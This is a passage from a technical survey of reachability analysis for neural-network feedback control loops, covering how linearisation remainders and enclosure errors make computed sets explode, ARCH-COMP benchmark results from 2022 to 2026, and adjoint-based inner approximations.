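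Even the best polynomial leaves a remainder, which both versions stored in a box rebuilt at every step. On a system with a sigmoid in its damping, both hit the same limit at degree 8 and above. Their sets exploded once the box was about 1 wide, although the true set stayed bounded and eventually contracted to a point. Xie and Alanwar attribute this limit to the wrapping effect and propose using Lohner's rotating frames to address it.

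## Why a small increase in the disturbance can cause a sudden explosion

In a linear loop, doubling the disturbance bound doubles the spread that the disturbance causes. If the plant or the network is nonlinear, a small increase in the bound can turn a set that settles at a modest width into one that grows without limit. This happens because a wider set has a larger remainder, and adding that remainder makes the next set wider.

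### The remainder of a linearised plant

When a tool linearises a plant, it replaces each component fᵢ of the model with its tangent at the centre of the current set. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the tangent at a state that differs from the centre by δ is exactly

½ δᵀHᵢ(ξ)δ,

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ, and ξ is some point between the centre and the state. The theorem doesn't say where ξ is, so the tool uses the largest magnitude Mⱼₖ that each second derivative reaches anywhere in the set. If the set has half-widths r₁, r₂ and so on, the error is at most

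½ Σ Mⱼₖ rⱼ rₖ,

summed over all j and k. Every term contains a product of two half-widths, so doubling them all quadruples the bound. The growth is often faster still, because the second derivatives can reach larger values in a larger set.

In continuous time, the feedback occurs even within a single step, because the remainder widens the set during the step and the tool has to bound the second derivatives over this wider set. The bound in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) is valid only while the trajectory stays inside an area chosen in advance. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) describes a common way to handle this. The tool starts with an assumed error set, computes the states reachable with that error, and then computes the error over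 all those states. If the result doesn't fit inside the assumed set, the tool enlarges the set and tries again.

There may be no guess that works. Take one state variable that moves only because of the error. Over a step of length h, a guess of ψ widens the set from r to r + hψ, so the guess is valid if

½M(r + hψ)² ≤ ψ.

Solving this for ψ shows that a valid guess exists only if h is at most 1/(2Mr), so doubling the set's width halves the longest usable step. A discrete-time tool avoids this problem because it evaluates the error only once, over the current set. The feedback therefore operates only from one step to the next.

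### A model with a threshold

The following model is an illustration, not the algorithm of any particular tool. Let r(k) be the half-width of a one-dimensional set, with

r(k+1) = a r(k) + c r(k)² + w.

The linear part of the loop shrinks the set by the factor a, which is below 1. The term c r² is the remainder, so c is half the bound on the second derivative. This term can also represent the network's relaxation error, which can grow with the square of the width. The disturbance adds w.

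At each step, the linear part subtracts (1 − a)r from the half-width r, and the remainder adds c r². The net reduction is largest at r = (1 − a)/(2c), where it equals (1 − a)²/(4c). If w is larger than this maximum, the set grows at every step, whatever its width, but if w is smaller, a set that starts from a known state settles at a finite width.

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.005. Starting from a known state, the half-widths are:

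| w | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.055 | settles at 0.055 |
| 0.006 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.19 | passes 1 at step 122 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | exploded | exploded | passes 1 at step 24 |

Once the quadratic term dominates, the number of digits in the half-width roughly doubles at each step. In the last row, the half-width grows from 1.2 at step 24 to over a million at step 30.

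The threshold depends strongly on how quickly the loop contracts. Raising a from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the contraction and cuts the threshold to a quarter of its value, 0.00125. A barely stable loop can therefore tolerate very little disturbance in this kind of analysis.

A wide initial set can cause the same explosion even with no disturbance. If w = 0, the set shrinks to a point when its initial half-width is below (1 − a)/c = 0.2 and explodes when it is above. With w = 0.004, the limit on the initial half-width falls to 0.145.

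The reduction experiments by Krsmanović and colleagues show a similar sensitivity. They ran the enzyme model from two initial sets, one five times as wide as the other. With Girard's reduction at order 3, the final width was 1.69 for the wide set and 0.0255 for the narrow one, a ratio of 66. At order 20, the ratio was 19. Combastel's method at order 3 completed the analysis of the narrow set but exploded on the wide one. Some of the disproportion may come from the enzyme model, which is nonlinear. But the true sets don't depend on the order, so the fall from 66 to 19 must come from the computation.

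### How a short horizon hides a divergence

At step 20, the model's half-width is 0.039 for w = 0.004 and 0.063 for w = 0.006. A 50% larger disturbance makes the set 60% wider, which looks almost proportional. Yet the set for w = 0.004 settles, while the set for w = 0.006 explodes a hundred steps later.

The delay occurs because the set grows very slowly around r = 0.1, where contraction almost balances the other terms. For w = 0.006, it grows by only 0.001 per step there. The number of steps needed to pass this region is roughly proportional to 1/√(w − 0.005), so it increases as w approaches the threshold from above. With w = 0.0051, the half-width takes about 424 steps to pass 1, while with w = 0.0049 it settles at 0.086. At step 50, the half-widths are still close, at 0.074 and 0.070, so a 50-step analysis couldn't show that only the first will explode, but an analysis over CartPole's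 500 control steps would.

A result over a short horizon is a valid proof for that horizon, but it gives little indication of whether the same tool could handle a longer horizon or a slightly larger disturbance.

### When the quadratic growth is real

Whether the explosion is real depends on the sign of the curvature. For the loop

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.5x(k)² + w(k),

the quadratic term pushes positive states further out. If the disturbance is 0.006 at every step, the state follows exactly the recursion above and passes 1 at step 122. No better enclosure could prevent this, because the trajectory exists. The true set is lopsided, however. With disturbances between −0.006 and 0.006, the state never falls below about −0.048, because the quadratic term pushes negative states back towards zero.

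Now replace the loop with x(k+1) = 0.9 sin(x(k)) + w(k). It has the same slope at zero, but the sine flattens out, so large deviations shrink more than the tangent predicts. The remainder bound takes only the size of the curvature into account and allows the error to push outwards. The second derivative is −0.9 sin(x). A tool can either use its global maximum of 0.9 or bound it separately over each set, which gives 0.9 sin(r) for small sets. The long-run half-widths are:

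| Disturbance bound | True set | Local curvature bound | Global curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.061 | explodes |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | explodes | explodes |

The local bound raises the threshold from 0.0056 to about 0.018, but it also fails at 0.02. The real state can never exceed 0.92 because the sine is at most 1. Enclosing the sine's range directly, in addition to using the tangent, would have stopped both explosions.

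*Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (2023) uses global curvature constants of this kind, calculated once before the analysis. It multiplies them by a bound on how far the state can stray from a planned trajectory. The error bound still shrinks when the set does, but it doesn't get tighter in regions where the plant is nearly linear.

### Shorter steps and more enclosures

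For linear plants, a shorter time step can solve the accuracy problem. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that the error carried over from each step shrinks with the square of the step size. Halving the step enough times therefore meets any error bound, provided the algorithm avoids wrapping. The method in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) shortens the steps only where the safety proof requires it, which made it 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods on high-dimensional benchmarks.

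Nonlinear plants have an error that shorter steps can't remove. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, write the error from one step of length Δt as

Δt × (a term that shrinks with Δt + a term that shrinks with the set's width).

Halving Δt halves the error that the width causes in each step but doubles the number of steps, so the width's total contribution over the horizon stays about the same. Only the error term from the step length disappears as Δt shrinks.

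Each additional step can also bring another order reduction. To choose a step size, the 2021 method by Wetzlinger and colleagues estimates the new size of the set as

(1 + 2ζ)(p r + e),

where p is the plant's scaling, e is the error from approximating the plant, and ζ is the reduction error that the tool allows, relative to the size of the set. The default for linearised plants, ζ = 0.0005, multiplies the size by 1.001 per step. That is only 11% over 100 steps, but it is a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 steps and about 22,000 over 10,000. These are upper estimates, because a reduction doesn't always use up its whole allowance.

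The method picks the step that minimises the estimated size of the final set. For the first step of the jet-engine benchmark, this was 0.0071 seconds. In a model of an algal bloom, it used very short steps between 10.6 and 11.6 seconds, while the trajectory turned sharply, and much longer ones afterwards. The final sets on two competition benchmarks were among the tightest, although experts had tuned the other tools by hand. But even with good step sizes, linearisation gave loose sets on the Van der Pol oscillator and the Rössler attractor. Polynomial zonotopes, which can keep the quadratic terms linked to the state, generally gave tighter results.

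The threshold model shows how the extra enclosures can use up a loop's stability. Split each step into n shorter ones, and divide the contraction 1 − a, the coefficient c and the disturbance w by n. Without any reduction error, the threshold per original step remains 0.005. If every short step also enlarges the set by 0.1%, it becomes:

| Short steps per original step | Largest disturbance per original step |
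|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.0041 |
| 50 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | practically zero |

With 100 short steps, the loop contracts by 0.1% per step, and the reduction cancels all of that contraction. This calculation leaves out the benefit of shorter steps, so it doesn't give the best step size, but it shows why the shortest possible step is not the best.

A tool can choose any time step within a control period, but the controller sets the period itself. If the period is long, errors grow uncorrected until the next sample, and the wider set has a larger remainder. A shorter period requires the tool to enclose the network more often over the same horizon. If W bounds the disturbance per control step instead of per second, halving the period also doubles the number of full-size disturbances per second.

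### Linearisation error as a second disturbance

Since the remainder acts like an additional disturbance, a controller can be designed to counteract both. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) plan a trajectory together with a feedback controller that keeps the state close to it. The controller is not a neural network, but in one experiment the plant model is. The method computes a tube, a sequence of sets around the trajectory that contains every disturbed state.

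The usual interval method bounds every second derivative over the whole box of possible states and inputs. Fang and colleagues instead move from the centre of the box to the actual point one coordinate at a time. While the first coordinate changes, the others stay at their central values, so the second derivatives for that step need to be bounded only along a line. Later steps need bounds over larger parts of the box. For a centred box, the resulting bound is never looser than the usual one. The calculation also uses the fact that a squared deviation can't be negative, so the error interval may lie mostly on one side of zero.

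Second derivatives are hard to bound tightly for a neural plant model. The method therefore subtracts the tangent from CROWN's linear upper and lower bounds. The differences are also linear, so finding their extreme values over a box takes little computation.

The method then represents the error interval as a shift of the centre plus one generator per state variable. It adds these generators to those of the real disturbance and propagates both through the same closed-loop matrices. The resulting half-widths determine the box over which the method bounds the linearisation error at that step. This is the same feedback as in the threshold model, but here the optimiser can weaken it. It can lower a by choosing a feedback controller that shrinks deviations faster, and lower c by choosing a trajectory through less curved regions.

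Fang and colleagues compared the error bounds on a satellite with seven states and a quadrotor with twelve. On the mildly nonlinear satellite, all methods gave bounds close to the largest errors found by random sampling. The methods differed more on the quadrotor, where global curvature estimates were loose for small boxes and the usual interval method became loose for large ones. The new bound was the tightest on both systems and took less than a millisecond to compute. CORA's implementation of the interval method took 12 seconds for the satellite and 227 seconds for the quadrotor.

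Including the linearisation error made the satellite's tube only 4% wider on average. The tube was also 20% smaller than the one from the 2023 method with global constants. For a neural model of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, including the error made the tube 99% wider. Some of that widening was necessary, because simulated trajectories left the tube that ignored the error, but how much is less clear. Penalising the error during planning reduced the widths by 8%, while forcing the error intervals to be centred on zero made the tube 25% larger.

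Fang and colleagues also ran immrax on the closed loop of a six-state planar quadrotor, and its computed set diverged after a few steps. Their own tube stayed bounded for all 40 steps, which proves that the true set did too, so immrax's divergence came entirely from its enclosures. Their tube also stayed bounded over a separate 7,500-step plan for the same quadrotor.

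## What the benchmarks show

Four tools competed on twelve problems in ARCH-COMP 2026. Besides CORA and immrax, they were CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. All four ran on the same 64-core server, so their computing times can be compared, although the developers could tune the settings for each problem.

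We can learn little about disturbances from the competition because its problems contain hardly any. The general equation Sasaki and colleagues give for its loops has a state and a control input but no disturbance term. One problem, Unicycle, adds a very small disturbance, and another, VerticalCAS, includes a pilot whose exact acceleration is unknown. In the other ten problems, the width of the reachable sets comes entirely from the initial set and the computation.

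### Unicycle and its disturbance of 0.0001

Unicycle is a simple model of a car with a position (x₁, x₂), a heading x₃ and a speed x₄:

ẋ₁ = x₄ cos x₃, ẋ₂ = x₄ sin x₃, ẋ₃ = u₂, ẋ₄ = u₁ + w,

with w between −0.0001 and 0.0001. A network with 500 ReLU neurons sets u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The car starts about 10.5 length units from the origin and has ten seconds, or 50 control steps, to reach a small region around it.

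To estimate how much w can matter, suppose the control inputs stay exactly as they would be without it. After t seconds, w has changed the speed by at most 0.0001t. After ten seconds it has therefore moved the car by at most 0.0001 × 10²/2 = 0.005 in any direction. The initial ranges matter much more:

| Source of uncertainty | Total spread in position after 10 s |
|---|---|
| Initial position, 0.05 wide in each coordinate | 0.05 |
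| Initial speed, 0.01 wide | up to 0.1 |
| Initial heading, 0.01 radians wide | about 0.1 |
| Disturbance | up to 0.01 |

If all four acted along the same line, they would add up to about 0.27, and the disturbance would contribute 4% of that. The estimate leaves out how the network reacts to the changed state. A good controller reduces the spread, but a network with steep slopes could amplify it.

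CORA verified Unicycle in 8.0 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 10.5 and JuliaReach in 7.1, while immrax has no result for it. In JuliaReach's simulations the car reached the goal region only at the last moment, so the proof needed a precise final set. JuliaReach got one by splitting the initial set into 21 boxes, with three pieces for x₁ and seven for the heading. It did not split the speed, the state the disturbance w acts on. This fits the estimate that the heading matters about ten times as much as the disturbance.

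JuliaReach also simplified the disturbance by treating w as an unknown constant, so its proof covers every fixed value between −0.0001 and 0.0001 but not a value that changes over time. In some loops this makes a big difference. For example, in the loop x(k+1) = −0.9x(k) + w(k), a constant disturbance of 0.01 leaves the state at about 0.005 in the long run, because the disturbance at each step partly cancels the effect of the one before. A disturbance of the same size that changes sign at every step drives the state's magnitude toward 0.1, 19 times as far.

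Holding the disturbance constant probably matters little for Unicycle, since the estimate of 0.005 applies whether or not the disturbance varies. It makes the computation easier, because a Taylor model can treat a constant disturbance as one more uncertain initial value. Sasaki and colleagues do not state how CORA and CROWN-Reach modelled w, and the problem description defines it only as a bounded error, without specifying whether it may vary.

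### Unicycle from 2022 to 2026

Four earlier competition reports contain results for the same problem: Manzanas Lopez (2022), Manzanas Lopez (2023), Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, and Manzanas Lopez (2025). The table gives the computing times in seconds, with a dash where a tool did not take part:

| Year | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | POLAR | NNV |
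|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.9 | – | 93 (24 boxes) | 4.8 | not verified |
| 2023 | 12.7 | – | 61 (24 boxes) | – | not verified |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 37 (21 boxes) | – | not verified |
| 2025 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 16 (21 boxes) | – | not verified |
| 2026 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21 boxes) | – | – |

The tools have run on the same hardware only since 2023, so the 2022 times cannot be compared with later ones. JuliaReach's speed-up came from software and settings. Between 2023 and 2024, its developers lowered the order of the Taylor expansion in time from 10 to 3 and loosened the error tolerance from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1, and the proof still succeeded with three fewer boxes. The drop from 16 to 7 seconds in 2026 followed a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries.

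NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, failed on Unicycle in all four years it took part. Its developers attributed this to their methods being too conservative, meaning that the computed sets were too large. The disturbance is unlikely to be the cause, because it adds so little to the spread. Running NNV with w set to zero would test this, but none of the reports includes such a run.

The 2024 edition also included GoTube, a statistical tool that accepted Unicycle in 3.5 seconds. GoTube builds its enclosure by optimising over trajectories. Its competition results hold with 90% confidence, so they are evidence about the true set but not proof.

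### The uncertain pilot in VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS models an aircraft descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below. Every second, one of nine small networks issues an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a short list. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses.

This choice works like a large disturbance. Under the advisory "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity or not at all. If that advisory stayed in force for all ten steps, the choice alone could shift the altitude by about 200 feet either way, compared with an initial range of four feet. In practice the networks change the advisory, and several other advisories narrow the choice to accelerations between a quarter and a third of gravity.

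No 2026 entrant computed a set for all the choices together. The rules let tools fix the acceleration to the middle option at every step or to the option that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions and agreed on all eight results:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration at each step |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
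| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

JuliaReach ran only the middle version and got the same results. At −22.5 the outcome depends on the pilot, so VerticalCAS is the only problem in the competition where uncertainty after the start visibly changes the outcome.

The falsified results also hold for the original problem, because each one comes from a sequence of accelerations that the pilot could choose. The verified result at −19.5 doesn't extend to it, because picking the worst acceleration at each step need not give the worst sequence. A different altitude now can trigger a different advisory later. Three options at each of ten steps would give 59,049 sequences, and each of the two strategies tests only one per starting state. Fixing the acceleration also removes the growth in the reachable set that a disturbance would cause,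 so these results don't show how well the tools handle that growth.

### Large sets without any disturbance

The clearest failures are on problems with no disturbance. The table below shows six such problems. It leaves out immrax, which analysed a different version of the loop, and it gives the number of pieces where a tool split the initial set:

| Problem | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
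|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | verified | verified | verified |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 | verified | verified, 12 pieces | verified, 240 pieces |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | unknown | verified, 225 pieces | verified, 72 pieces |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 50 | verified | verified, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
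| CartPole | 500 | verified for a smaller initial set | unknown | no result |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of control steps. All three tools verified cruise control over 50 steps in less than four seconds, while JuliaReach took over a minute for TORA's 20 steps and almost 14 minutes for the double pendulum's 20. Both pendulum links start with angles and angular velocities anywhere between 1.0 and 1.3, and the equations contain products and sines of these quantities. Wide initial sets and strong curvature in the dynamics can evidently make a problem hard even over a short horizon.

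### Why Docking remains unsolved

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity coordinate between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons.

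CORA's set explodes on this problem. The plant is linear, so linearisation errors can't be the reason. The true growth is probably modest. With the thrusters off, and ignoring the very small orbital terms, the velocity range would widen each position range from 36 metres to about 58 over the 40 seconds. The likely causes are therefore the network bounds, which have to cover a wide range of positions, and the set enclosures.

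Sasaki and colleagues also blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only constraint of its kind in the competition. The limit is tight even at the start. At one corner of the initial set, with position (70, 70) and both velocities at 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimated the speed by 2% would violate the limit before the spacecraft moved. But the limit doesn't affect the set's width, so it can't make the set explode. CORA would therefore have trouble with this problem even under a looser limit, and a tool that computes much tighter enclosures might still fail under the present one.

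JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the velocity range to ±0.14. The smaller range reduces the growth of the set, but it also makes the rule much easier to satisfy. The highest initial speed falls to 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance, and the margin at the same corner grows from 0.007 to 0.205. So we can't tell from this success which of the two obstacles had stopped the tool. JuliaReach has still improved considerably since the 2022 and 2023 editions, when it could only handle positions between 87 and 89 metres and velocities within ±0.01.

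GoTube's 2024 results on the docking problem also suggest that the speed limit is hard to prove even without accumulated errors. Its developers say it doesn't accumulate enclosure errors from one time step to the next. It computed a set for the full problem, but it could confirm the speed limit only after the radius of the initial set was halved. It needed a looser accuracy setting for the full initial set, though, so its own enclosure may have contributed to the failure.

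In 2022, POLAR tested only four corner pieces of the initial set, each 4 metres wide in position and 0.04 metres per second wide in velocity. It found no violation in any of them and took about 57 seconds per piece. Covering the whole initial set with pieces of that size would take 15,876 runs, or more than ten days if run one after another.

### Quadrotor and the effect of better network bounds

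The quadrotor has 12 states, six of which start anywhere within ±0.4. After five seconds, or 50 control steps, its altitude must lie between 0.94 and 1.06. CORA proved this for the whole initial set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces and took about 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for initial ranges of ±0.004, 100 times narrower in each of the six dimensions, so it would take 10¹² boxes of that size to fill the original set.

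CORA's proof shows that the true final altitudes span at most 0.12. Any width beyond that in another tool's final altitude range contains no reachable states.

In the 2023 report, Manzanas Lopez notes that CORA could not verify the quadrotor when it used linear approximations for all neurons, but succeeded after refining some of them. The plant and initial set were the same, so the first attempt must have failed because the network bounds were too loose. A 2022 version, which used a quadratic polynomial for the first nonlinear layer and linear ones for the rest, also succeeded but took more than an hour. Adaptive refinement cut this to six minutes in 2023, and later versions reduced it to about half a minute.

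The linear version's failure doesn't show that network error made up most of the width. A set only slightly too wide for the goal region would also have failed, and the reports don't give the final widths.

### CartPole and the cost of frequent control

In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, ten times as many as in any other problem in the table. During the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001.

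CORA verified this in 227 seconds after cutting every initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original four-dimensional volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the problem, and the other two tools have no result. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the enclosures more conservative because the tool has to switch between the network and the plant so many times.

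A rough calculation suggests that a tool accurate enough for the quadrotor may still be far too loose for CartPole. In CartPole, positions in CORA's reduced set start within ±0.04 and must shrink to within ±0.001 in 400 steps, so the computed width has to fall by about 0.9% per step on average, including all enclosure errors. An avoidable error of 1% per step would multiply the width by 54 over those 400 steps, but only by 1.6 over the quadrotor's 50. This assumes that the error per step is similar in both problems, and the reports include no measurements of it.

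GoTube accepted CartPole for the full initial set in 2024. If that result is correct, the true reachable set settles within the limits, and the other tools failed because of their computations. This is likely but not proven, because GoTube's result has only 90% confidence and CORA's result for the smaller initial set doesn't cover the remaining states.

### What a disagreement between tools proves

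When one tool verifies a problem and another returns "unknown", the first tool's proof shows that no reachable state breaks the rule. If the second tool's set extends into the forbidden region, that part must be false growth. The second tool's error in that direction is at least the distance its set extends into the region. The total error may be much larger, since even the successful tool's set may be too wide.

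By this argument, JuliaReach's failure on the quadrotor and CORA's on the double pendulum both come from the tools' computations. Neither tool is always tighter. CORA handles the quadrotor's full initial set, while JuliaReach handles only a tiny part of it, but on the double pendulum JuliaReach succeeds with 72 pieces and CORA fails.

Older results from NNV show the same dependence on the method. In the 2025 edition, Manzanas Lopez reports that NNV split TORA's initial set into 768 pieces for the controller with a tanh output and 384 for the sigmoid one, while JuliaReach needed no splitting for either. For the ReLU controller, JuliaReach used 240 pieces, and the report mentions no splitting for NNV. The single pendulum needed 1,400 pieces in NNV and 12 in JuliaReach. The true reachable sets were the same for both tools, so these differences must come from how the tools represent and enclose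 sets.

Two tools' results are comparable only if both tools solve the same problem. For the single pendulum, immrax found a violation in 2026, while the other three tools proved safety. The results differ because immrax updates the network's output continuously instead of once every 0.05 seconds, and a simulation confirms that the continuous version misses the target. For attitude control, a problem about turning a rigid body, the 2026 results table lists immrax's outcome as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. JuliaReach also changes the Unicycle problem, though much less, by treating the disturbance as constant.

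When every tool fails, as on the full docking problem, comparing their verdicts doesn't show how much of the growth is real. The three tools that succeeded on Unicycle proved that the final set fits inside the goal region, but their agreement doesn't show how much of the region it fills.

### Do modest disturbances cause failure within a few steps?

On the competition's one problem with an explicit disturbance, three tools kept the computed set inside the safe region for 50 steps. The competition results therefore don't support the common claim that even modest disturbances push a neural feedback loop's computed set out of the safe region within a few steps, but they hardly count against it either, because the disturbance is so small.

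How plausible the claim is depends on the method. The following loops start from a known state and have the plant x' = x + u + w. The table shows how far the state can get after five steps, as a multiple of the disturbance bound:

| Controller | True spread | State and input treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 1.9 | 13 |
| u = −0.9x | 1.1 | 26 |

With the second controller and the crude bounds, a disturbance of 4% of the distance to the edge of the safe region would be enough to push the computed set out within five steps. Pushing the real state out would take a disturbance of about 90% of that distance. So when the tool ignores the link between the network and the state, a small disturbance can push the computed set out of the safe region even though it would not push the real state out.

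Most problems also start from a range of states, in which case the disturbance may contribute very little to an explosion. In Unicycle, the initial speed range has a half-width of 0.005, and the disturbance can change the speed by 0.00002 per control step. If a tool's error made the speed range grow by 10% per step, then by the formula for a one-dimensional linear loop, the disturbance's contribution to the range's width would be at most 4% of the initial range's contribution over any horizon.

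In some of the competition's loops, actual trajectories leave the safe region quickly, even without a disturbance. In the JuliaReach results, the airplane problem violates its safety specification within seven control periods when every initial value is at its maximum. The double pendulum with the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification within eighteen. Tighter enclosures therefore can't prove these loops safe.

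In the single pendulum benchmark, lowering the maximum initial angle by 0.025 radians was enough to make an unsafe loop safe. The pendulum's angle must be at most 1 radian from half a second onwards. In the 2022 and 2023 editions, the initial angle could be as large as 1.2 radians, and the tools found a violation within eleven control periods. The 2024 edition lowered this maximum to 1.175 radians, and CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV all verified that the loop meets the requirement.

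If the control inputs stayed the same, a constant angular acceleration of 0.2, roughly a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity in this model, would also shift the angle by about 0.025 radians in half a second. A modest disturbance might therefore make the pendulum truly unsafe after ten or eleven steps, even without an explosion of the reachable set, because the loop has almost no margin. This estimate ignores the controller's reaction, and nobody in the competition has tested it.

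### Experiments that add noise

Outside the competition, Everett and colleagues computed sets for a six-state quadrotor over twelve steps, once without noise and once with bounded noise on both the motion and the measurements the network receives. Comparing the two cases shows the combined effect of the noise, but not how the width of the sets depends on the disturbance bound or how much each kind of noise contributes. Jafarpour and colleagues include a bounded disturbance in a platoon of vehicles, but they use the example to test how computing time grows with the number of vehicles and don't vary the disturbance.

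The result closest to the claim is that immrax diverged on the planar quadrotor of Fang and colleagues. But that loop had no neural controller, and the experiment didn't establish whether immrax would also have diverged with a smaller disturbance.

The competition reports from 2022 to 2026 test each problem at no more than one disturbance bound. They also give verdicts, computing times and plots rather than the reachable set's width at each step, so they don't show whether the set grows in proportion to the disturbance or grows sharply beyond a threshold. The 2026 problems include no measurement noise.

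Unicycle would be a convenient problem for such a test, since three tools already solve it. With the control inputs unchanged, the estimate for larger disturbances is:

| Disturbance bound | Change in speed after 10 s | Change in position after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | up to 0.001 | up to 0.005 |
| 0.001 | up to 0.01 | up to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | up to 0.1 | up to 0.5 |

The goal region extends 0.6 to either side of the origin in x₁ and 0.2 in x₂. At a disturbance bound of 0.001, the disturbance should still leave most of this space free, so a tool's failure would probably be due to its own errors. At 0.01, the true reachable set might no longer fit in the goal region, depending on how well the network corrects the car's course, so a failure would be hard to interpret without a separate estimate of the true set.

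## Measuring the real part of the growth

An over-approximation can be wider than the true reachable set, and its width alone does not show by how much. An inner approximation limits this excess, because the loop can reach every state in it. If the inner approximation has width I in some coordinate and the over-approximation has width O, the true width lies between them, so the excess is at most O − I. A tighter over-approximation of width O′ shows that the first one's excess is at least O − O′, as in the comparison of reduction methods.

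### Why random simulation falls short

Simulation is the easiest way to get an inner estimate, since the loop can reach every simulated state, up to rounding and integration errors. It works well when only a few initial values are uncertain, but badly for disturbances, because independent random disturbances tend to cancel.

For the sum of 50 uniformly distributed disturbances of at most 0.01, the worst case of 0.5 is about twelve standard deviations out, and more runs help very little:

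| Random runs | Largest sum to expect | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 billion | 0.24 | 48% |

The probability that a single run gets within 10% of the worst case is about 3 in 10⁴⁵. Random simulation also underestimates how fast the worst case grows. From 50 to 200 steps, the worst case quadruples, while the standard deviation only doubles.

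Shorter time steps make this worse if the simulation draws a new disturbance at every step. The disturbance's limits per second stay the same, but the simulation makes more draws, which can cancel each other. Lew and colleagues point out that the error of this kind of sampling therefore increases as the time steps get shorter.

For the plain sum, one run with the disturbance held at 0.01 gives the worst case. The worst disturbance is less obvious in other loops, such as the double integrator with the feedback u = −0.04p − 0.4v and a disturbance of at most 0.01 on the velocity. A constant disturbance has no long-run effect on the velocity in this loop, because the system settles at a shifted position and stops, but other disturbances within the same bound can bring the velocity to 0.041.

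### The adjoint

To find the worst disturbance, we need to know how much a small push at each step changes the final velocity. A vector called the adjoint, p, records this. (From here on, p is the adjoint and not the position.) At the end of the run it equals the direction of interest, here (0, 1) for velocity. Multiplying it by the transpose of the loop's matrix M takes it one step back. Starting from the last disturbance and going backwards, its velocity component is

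1, 0.6, 0.32, 0.128, 0, −0.08, −0.13, −0.16, …

and it stays negative from there on. The worst disturbance therefore pushes backwards for most of the run and forwards during the last four steps. The early pushes move the system back, so the position feedback is already accelerating it forwards when the late pushes arrive. The absolute values add up to 4.1, and multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.041.

In a nonlinear loop, the effect of a disturbance depends on the trajectory, which the disturbance also changes. We know the state at the start and the adjoint at the end, but neither can be integrated over the whole horizon without the other. Solving this problem separately for each direction is slow, and the solver may converge to a disturbance that is only locally the worst.

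Lew and colleagues avoid this by choosing the adjoint at the start instead. Their loop has the form

ẋ = f(t, x) + g(t, x)w,

where f includes the controller and g determines how the disturbance acts on the state. The method has four steps:

1. Choose many unit vectors d, spread evenly over a sphere. For a system with two states, the sphere is a circle.
2. For each one, set p(0) = d. If the initial state is uncertain, start at the boundary point of the initial set whose outward normal is d.
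3. Integrate the state forwards together with the adjoint equation ṗ = −(∇f + ∇g w)ᵀp. At every moment, let w be the point of W that lies furthest in the direction gᵀp. If W is a ball of radius r, this is r gᵀp/‖gᵀp‖.
4. Take the convex hull of the resulting states at each time of interest.

We don't know in advance which final direction a given d leads to, but the full sphere of starting directions covers all the final ones. Lew and colleagues prove that using every d gives exactly the convex hull of the true reachable set. A finite number of directions gives a set inside that hull.

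The hull is enough for measuring growth, since a set and its convex hull have the same width in every direction. But the hull of a nonconvex set also contains unreachable states, so it may overlap an unsafe region that the loop can't enter. Proving the loop unsafe requires one of the trajectories to enter the region itself.

Once the spacing between directions is small, halving it cuts the bound on the method's error to a quarter. With two states, halving the spacing takes twice as many directions. The quadrotor benchmark has 12 states, so its directions lie on an eleven-dimensional sphere, and halving the spacing takes about 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many.

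### Smooth functions and rounded boxes

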